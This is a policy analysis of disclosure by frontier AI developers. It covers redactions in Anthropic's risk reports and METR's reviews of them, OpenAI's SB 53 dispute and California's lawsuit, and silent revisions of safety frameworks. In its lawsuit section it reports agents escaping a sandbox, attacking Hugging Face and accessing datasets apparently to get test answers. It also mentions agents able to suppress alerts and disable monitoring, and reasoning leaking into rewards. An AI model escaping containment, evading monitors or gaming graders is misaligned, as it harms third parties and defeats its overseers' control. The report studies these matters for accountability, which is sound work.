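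This worked better when models scored below experts. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of nearly 40 points over experts on the virology test is too large for a small sample to explain, so the test can no longer help rule out the danger. The more important evidence now comes from uplift studies and tests of safeguards, and the first version of STREAM doesn't fully cover either.

An appendix to the standard contains early advice on uplift studies. A study lasting a few days may miss what a novice could learn over several months. For safety, participants may work with a harmless substitute that is easier or harder to handle than the real material. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess how closely their volunteers resemble them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how they chose the task and what the study could not show.

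The Frontier Model Forum would publish who took part in uplift studies and how they performed, but would keep the detailed methods among trusted experts or fully private. The public would then learn least about the methods that are now most important. A second version of STREAM could set minimum reporting requirements for uplift studies, such as the number and experience of participants, the length of the study, and the effect size with its uncertainty interval. Developers could publish all of these without describing the task.

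## Anthropic's risk reports and what the public versions leave out

Before releasing a model, a developer has to weigh the results of benchmarks and uplift studies, and also judge whether the model would misbehave, whether the safeguards would hold, and how much harm could follow if they didn't. Anthropic sets out this overall judgement in periodic risk reports and removes some passages before publication. The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to material the public can't see, which gives outsiders a rare chance to learn how much that material mattered.

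### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. It covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that the report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

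Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. It supported the rating with eight claims, and four of them show how the argument works:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected.
- If a model did have it, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

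Anthropic gives four kinds of support for the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training these models actually received, and the results of its alignment tests.

The overall risk depends on both of the last two claims. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the model is badly misaligned, "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would stop it, and a badly misaligned model would cause a catastrophe if they failed. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If evidence lowered a reader's estimate of the safeguards' chance of success to 30%, the estimated risk would rise to 1.4%. Anthropic might call both figures "low", so a passage could matter a good deal to a careful reader without changing the headline rating.

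*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, states that the misalignment risk rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The post also notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests.

Anthropic also admitted that two models' written reasoning had leaked into the calculation of their rewards, in what it estimated was at least 2.7% of training episodes, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. Such leaks can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well with the grader. Anthropic aims to get the rate below 0.1%, so readers can check the next report against that target.

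In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found Anthropic's risk report moderately reassuring because the company had volunteered so much, some of it alarming. But this was on the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the public text.

### How Anthropic marks and explains redactions

Anthropic began redacting its risk reports with a pilot report in 2025. Anthropic (2025) removed text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit didn't justify. The company gave all the removed text to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

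Anthropic kept both grounds for removing text in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Under the commercial ground, Anthropic itself weighs a business interest against a public one. An outsider who has read the removed passages and can object to their removal is therefore an important check. METR received the five passages missing from the public version, along with other non-public evidence (METR, 2026).

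A report can also depend on private evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report. That section had no specific redactions for METR to assess, although its argument relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, but, like California's rule, this requirement doesn't cover evidence left out from the start.

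The August report includes an unusual check on its redactions, a review by Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude took 24 minutes, began by declaring its conflict of interest, and called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful. Claude also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. It wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account.

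Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. Readers at least learn that an important incident is missing, but not whether knowing about it would make them more or less worried. A review by one of the company's own models also can't replace an independent review.

### METR's October review of the misalignment section

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

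If Anthropic rates a model's risk as low because the model can't do much damage, it needs a new argument for each more capable successor, whereas an argument based on working safeguards may carry over to the next model. Someone basing a regulation or an insurance policy on a low rating would want to know which argument Anthropic was relying on.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples gave Jurkovic and colleagues a lower opinion of the company's safeguards than the public evidence supported. A reader of the public text could have reached the same overall rating as METR but placed too much confidence in the safeguards.

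METR could tell the public this without describing the examples. The statement shows readers which way the missing evidence points, which a redaction alone cannot do. It would be even more useful if METR also gave the size of the change, for instance by saying whether the examples would have altered its conclusion about a somewhat more capable model.

Outside review can also show readers that a sound conclusion was poorly supported. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but wrote that the February report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Later tests, and the lack of public reports of the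 model automating a key field, persuaded it.

### From "not yet" a factor of two to meeting the threshold

The reports assess automated research against a numerical threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version of its assessment.

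The public and private versions of the August report differed on how close Anthropic was. The table includes the private wording as given in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | Central estimate just below 2, probably too high if anything, but "plausible" that the real figure exceeds 2 |
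| Early November | S-1, the filing for Anthropic's share offering | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 10 | Amended S-1 | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public August report would have concluded that Anthropic was still below that threshold, while the private version showed that it was close to it. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less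 than two".

It is hard to see what secret the shorter wording protected. Anthropic could have written:

> Our central estimate is slightly below a factor of 2. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, but we may already have passed 2.

This version includes the fact the public most needed, that the company could not confidently rule out having passed its own threshold, without giving competitors a method for speeding up their own research.

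### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

METR had much more access for its November assessment. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not test the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though about 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

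The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider with only these figures could reasonably argue either that Anthropic was below the threshold or that it was well above it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Parts of METR's analysis of what might slow progress are also missing, which Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

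Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

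That defence combines a business reason with a safety reason. If rapid AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing details of how to do it could spread the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text they would have agreed to withhold on safety grounds alone. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it. It would have helped if METR had given a verdict on each redacted passage, or at least counted the redactions it considered justified on each ground.

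METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see which parts of the argument they can check and which they have to take on trust.

### What Anthropic told investors

The original October version of the S-1 warned investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is strong, but any frontier developer could make it, and no test result this year or next would disprove it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing as a whole played down the danger.

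The November amendment is much more informative because it gives Anthropic's position on whether the company has met a threshold in a published policy. Anthropic wrote that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since either an expected or an observed doubling counts.

The statement is narrower than METR's conclusion, which concerned progress that had already happened. The difference could partly come from their baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained period before AI was contributing much, so a doubling on METR's measure might be less than a doubling under the policy.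 Cotra nevertheless read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

An investor who had read only the August report would have seen Anthropic go from "not yet" to having met the threshold in under three months. A reader of the private version would have been much less surprised. The amendment came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing alone doesn't show that the assessment led to the amendment.

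### Disclosure in tiers

The main alternative to publishing everything is to sort details by reader, as the Frontier Model Forum proposes for biological tests. The public gets a short summary, and a regulator, auditor or other trusted reviewer gets a fuller version. Anthropic's risk reports already work roughly like this, but the company decides who reads the fuller version and what they may repeat.

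The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the regulator, the European AI Office, before putting one of the most powerful models on the market. The report must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

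The requirement to give failure conditions would have been useful for Anthropic's August report. If a low risk rating depends mainly on a model's limited capabilities, the developer would have to tell the regulator what increase in capability would undermine the rating. The public summary could also include that condition, since stating it need not reveal anything about training.

Model reports must also describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) points out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which details of internal use developers should disclose or make public. It suggests details about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to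 the training process a human expert reviews.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators or with third parties under confidentiality agreements. Developers would disclose some information, such as how an internal model is related to a public one, to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. They would also report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

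Applied to Anthropic's speed-up, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| The public, immediately | The estimate and its range, the distance from the threshold, the subject of each redaction, and a reviewer's statement on whether the missing evidence changed its view |
| A regulator or auditor | Scores for unreleased models, internal measurements, and the analysis of how much AI contributed |
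| The public, later | Details that no longer give competitors a useful advantage |

Disclosing even high-level figures carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift in computing power towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own. That is a reason to think carefully about what goes in the public tier. They also accept that summaries can't remove the risk of embarrassment, since a regulator may dislike what it finds. But that possibility is part of why disclosure is worthwhile.

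### Trusting the reviewer

Tiered disclosure leaves the public relying on whoever reads the full text. In a passage that Brinsa quotes, METR acknowledged that its November readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not deserve that much trust. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and notes that the company can revoke METR's authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would probably force METR to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

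METR's record suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic gives it. It found the February argument on automated research inadequate, the August misalignment case far from adequate, and the wording of the August speed-up figure too reassuring. It also took no payment for the November assessment. But METR discloses on its website that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and free computing tokens, and an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to avoid losing it.

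Anthropic's control over the text has varied between projects:

- For a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a draft that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text.
- For the October misalignment review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.
- For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

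The terms for METR's future work look better. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*), Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This addresses the objection about a veto, but not the objection that Anthropic granted the access and could end it.

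A regulator with a legal right to the full text would be harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz suggests a cruder version for the United States, in which Congress would subpoena METR's unredacted assessment. But regulators need technical help, and the same evaluators may be the people best able to give it. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, so that office's opinion might not be fully independent of METR's.

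Using several reviewers would reduce dependence on any one of them, especially if a company did not choose them all and they published their disagreements. Anthropic could also release the November evidence once it had lost its commercial value. Outsiders could then check whether METR had read it fairly, and METR would know from the start that they could do so.

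## Two attempts to hold OpenAI to its published safety statements

METR could look beyond Anthropic's published text because Anthropic allowed it to. Most outsiders have only the published text, but in California they can ask the state to enforce it. Two disputes in 2026, both involving OpenAI, tested how well that works. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, alleging that the company had misled the public about how it controlled the agents.

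### The disputed wording in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on February 5, 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level might carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help.

The card describes at length how OpenAI would stop customers from misusing the model. The argument was about safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring these safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

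OpenAI reads its framework differently. In a note in the card, it wrote that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the existing wording "ambiguous", accepted that the wording could seem to cover any internal use of a High-rated model, and promised to clarify it in future versions.

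OpenAI's reading makes some sense as risk analysis. The danger it describes is that a model running inside the company copies itself to outside computers or sabotages research. Hacking skill removes one obstacle to that, but a model that loses track of its task after an hour would still struggle to do it. But OpenAI may have published a different rule, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. OpenAI clarified them in the safety report that accompanied the release, so no one outside the company could object beforehand.

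### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute turns on a question of fact, and the card contains evidence on both sides.

| Evidence of autonomy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against 8 for the previous Codex model | It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks |
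| A US government testing centre saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours | In another outside test it often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions |
| OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" | It scored below OpenAI's threshold for matching a capable mid-career research engineer |

The first figure doesn't show that the model could reliably work alone, because OpenAI counted an attack as completed if the model managed it once in 16 attempts.

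OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. The card gives neither the model's score on that test nor a score that would have changed OpenAI's mind. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

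OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each half of its rule. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, the lack of a robust test would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

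OpenAI had monitored its internal use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could flag an action only after it had happened. The company conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. So if the framework required the extra safeguards, OpenAI probably did not have all of them.

### The sentence that could have settled it

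One more sentence in the card could have settled the factual question. With invented numbers, it might have read:

> We treat a model as having long-range autonomy if it completes, without help, at least 25 of our 50 tasks that take an engineer a week. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 6.

An outside evaluator with access to the tasks could have repeated the test, and anyone could have argued that 25 was too high a bar. But the sentence would not have settled what the framework meant. To settle that, OpenAI needed to publish a dated revision of the framework before the release.

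OpenAI could not honestly have written this sentence in February, since it had no such test. But it could have listed the scores on its substitute tests and admitted that no particular result would have triggered the safeguards. Readers would then have seen that OpenAI was relying on judgement alone to decide whether the condition was met. When a company makes a promise that depends on something nobody can measure, it is protected because outsiders cannot show that it broke the promise.

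OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the allegation appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and requires only that they follow those plans and be honest about them.

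### The assurances named in California's lawsuit

The second dispute began with the July break-in at Hugging Face. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the company for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

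California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares several of the company's public assurances with what he says happened. The table uses the state's summaries of those assurances, which may not match OpenAI's own words. No court has ruled on the allegations.

| Assurance, as the state summarises it | What the state alleges |
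|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| It tested models in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to contain them | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
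| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it puts on public models while it trained and experimented |

Some of these assurances are easier to contradict with evidence than others. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim, and logs showing that nobody looked at an agent's alerts for two days would be strong evidence against it. "Appropriate safeguards" is close to an opinion, and OpenAI could defend it by arguing that experts disagree about what was appropriate.

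Developers have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals when they test for dangerous abilities, because refusals can hide those abilities. Doing so is reckless only if the sandbox the model runs in can't contain it, so the state's allegation about removed safeguards depends largely on how weak the sandbox was and what OpenAI knew about it.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Even if all 27 public accounts were accurate, a reader who relied on them would count only about a third of the incidents. OpenAI could have prevented that undercount by publishing the total and explaining what it counted as an incident, even if it had to withhold the details of most of them.

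### The legal grounds and OpenAI's response

The state brings two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, on the theory that OpenAI's practices endanger the public. The complaint does not list SB 53 among the statutes on its first page or mention it in its opening allegations.

SB 53 could still play a part, because the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice is "unlawful". According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring that its own framework called for. SB 53 also penalises departures from a framework, so the same facts might support a claim under either law.

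The older Unfair Competition Law has some advantages for the state. It covers misleading statements on any subject, while SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that general assurances about sandboxes fall outside that ban. Courts applying the older law have generally asked whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, so the state may not have to prove that OpenAI knew its assurances were false.

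The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and a court order forcing the company to change its practices, which may matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

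OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes the last point, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

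Pusateri's first argument is weaker against the charge of misleading the public than against the charge of unsafe testing. If every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, that may help show that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, but it would also have been a reason not to promise strict control. Bonta made both charges in a statement quoted in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), saying that OpenAI had knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight "and misled the public about it".

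### Whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies vaguer

Unfortunately, both disputes could lead a cautious company lawyer to recommend vaguer commitments and fewer disclosures. The Midas Project had a case only because OpenAI's framework tied safeguards to a named rating. In the lawsuit, Bonta uses OpenAI's admissions as well as its assurances, so he would have had less to quote if OpenAI had admitted less. Boone reports that Bonta cites an early October disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later on how supervision gets harder as models improve.

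Either side could use the February card's admission about asynchronous monitoring. OpenAI could cite the passage as proof that it never claimed to watch everything in real time, and the state could cite it as proof that the company knew of a weakness five months before the attack. But a court might decide that the passage has little bearing on experimental test environments, because it concerns internal use of Codex.

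SB 53's good-faith exception makes some specific statements less risky. If OpenAI had written that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 6 of 50 week-long tasks, and someone later got it to complete 30 by using better tools, the original statement would probably still have been reasonable when OpenAI made it. But SB 53 has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. A company that promises to check every alert within an hour, and misses some through an honest mistake, has still departed from its framework. The law therefore protects specific test results better than specific promises, and companies have the most reason to write vaguely in their frameworks. The exception also applies only to SB 53, so it would not by itself defeat a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

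Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem in the annual reports of American companies, which must describe the risks to investors. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to count the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in these descriptions, relative to their length. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific descriptions, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. These are correlations, but they suggest that specific wording gives readers information that boilerplate doesn't. Anthropic's S-1 contains both a general warning about human extinction and a later, specific statement that the company had met a published threshold.

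But the software can't identify which details matter. It would rate a system card as specific for giving five benchmark scores near 100%, even if the card omitted the one failure rate a hospital needed.

Other research on annual reports suggests that lawsuits need not make companies' disclosures vaguer. A 1995 federal law shields companies from some suits over forecasts that turn out wrong if "meaningful" cautionary statements accompany them, and boilerplate warnings may not qualify. Nelson and Pritchard, in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), found that companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably. After regulators made risk descriptions compulsory, companies at lower risk of being sued improved theirs, and the gap narrowed.

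These companies had a reason to be specific because specific warnings protected them legally. Under SB 53's exception, a vague statement can also qualify if it is reasonable and made in good faith. California could change this by limiting the exception to developers that publish the evidence behind a statement, at least in summary. A company would then be safer writing "we reviewed 94% of alerts within a day" than "we monitor our models robustly".

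Even under current law, the lawsuit gives companies more reason to stop making broad assurances than to stop publishing measurements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived people with claims such as constant oversight and secure sandboxes. If OpenAI had published an accurate count of failures, it would have contradicted those claims before Bonta did. That would have embarrassed the company earlier but given it a better defense against the charge of deception.

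### How safety frameworks change without notice

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by rewriting its promises. SB 53 allows this, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers can learn from companies' explanations.

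Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, how much the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

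Companies had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or its general subject | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

On Zhu's stricter measure, which combines the last two rows, 64% of the changes were silent (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). These figures exclude xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of them.

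Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the number and changed the baseline to "historical rates". A reader could miss this change, especially as the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". METR could test Anthropic's claims about its research speed only because Anthropic's policy names a factor of two. To run the same check against DeepMind's revised wording, someone would first have to decide what "substantially" means.

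OpenAI's framework changed in a similar way. An early version committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where companies had published an account of their changes, they left out 70% of these on the strict measure, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall, because companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes, slightly under half of all changes were weakenings. Zhu does not claim that companies hid anything on purpose, and suggests that the people who write the accounts may be keener to describe what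 they have added.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass through 710 rows of data, and Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, which creates a possible conflict of interest. In later checks, also by Claude models, the codings often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly revealed a change. They agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one. Zhu has published the data and the coding instructions, so others can test both.

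### Why readers need dated versions

OpenAI has promised to clarify the wording at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If it adds "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the framework next year and explains that it has updated its approach to internal deployment, that explanation might satisfy SB 53. But a reader who found only the new text would conclude that the February release had plainly followed the rules, when the text in force at the time was ambiguous. To judge the release, the reader needs the version that applied on February 5.

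Old versions can be hard to find. Zhu had to take 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three versions that he knew existed. Companies had also changed the text of nine files under the same address or version label, and two of those changes materially altered a commitment. Two people could therefore cite the same version of a framework but have read different commitments. An auditor in Illinois would face this problem when checking whether a company had complied over a whole year.

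A developer can fix this with little effort by numbering and dating every version, keeping the old ones online, and naming the version it applied in each system card. It can also publish a redline, a copy with every deletion and addition marked. For one small Anthropic revision, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it did not disclose two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. Zhu found that 58 of those were silent on the strict measure.

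A redline doesn't show which changes matter, and after a thorough rewrite almost every line would be marked. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. The justification SB 53 requires explains why a framework changed, but the reader still has to work out what changed. The proportion of silent changes was 67% in revisions published after SB 53 took effect and 60% in earlier ones, although eight pairs are too few to establish a trend.

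Few companies are likely to publish such a list voluntarily, because it would show critics and prosecutors which promises the company had weakened. If a rule required every developer to publish one, the most open company would at least not be the only one doing so. European regulators could start without a new rule, since companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must already send the AI Office each updated framework within five business days. The office could compare the versions and publish the changes that the companies' accounts left out.

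## The European Union's template for summarising training content

The AI Office also enforces the EU's rule on training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The rule covers models well below the frontier and has no exemption for open-source models. Developers must use a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template includes a field for listing the websites from which the developer took the most content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all filled it in without naming any sites.

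### How detailed the summary has to be

Under Recital 107, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights under EU law. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The recital suggests that developers list their main collections of data, such as large public or private databases, and describe the rest in prose.

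"Comprehensive" means that a developer must cover every source it used at every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects the material. Because the summary need not be technically detailed, the developer does not have to list individual works. Under those two instructions alone, a company could mention all its sources and reveal little about any of them, so how much the summary discloses depends largely on the template.

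The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form and the reasons for it. The Commission intended the summary for people whose personal data a developer collected, businesses that want to know how diverse the data is before building on a model, and researchers studying a model's limits, as well as for copyright holders.

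### The template, field by field

The form begins with the developer's contact details, the model's exact name and version, the date it reached the EU market, and any earlier model it modifies. The developer then ticks the kinds of data it used and picks a size range for each.

| Kind of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
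| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These ranges are so broad that one model in the middle range for text could be trained on nearly 10,000 times as much text as another. They also do little to distinguish frontier models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the highest range for text. The developer also states when it last collected data and describes the languages covered. A hospital that works in Portuguese might learn that the data includes Portuguese, but not how little of the text is in that language.

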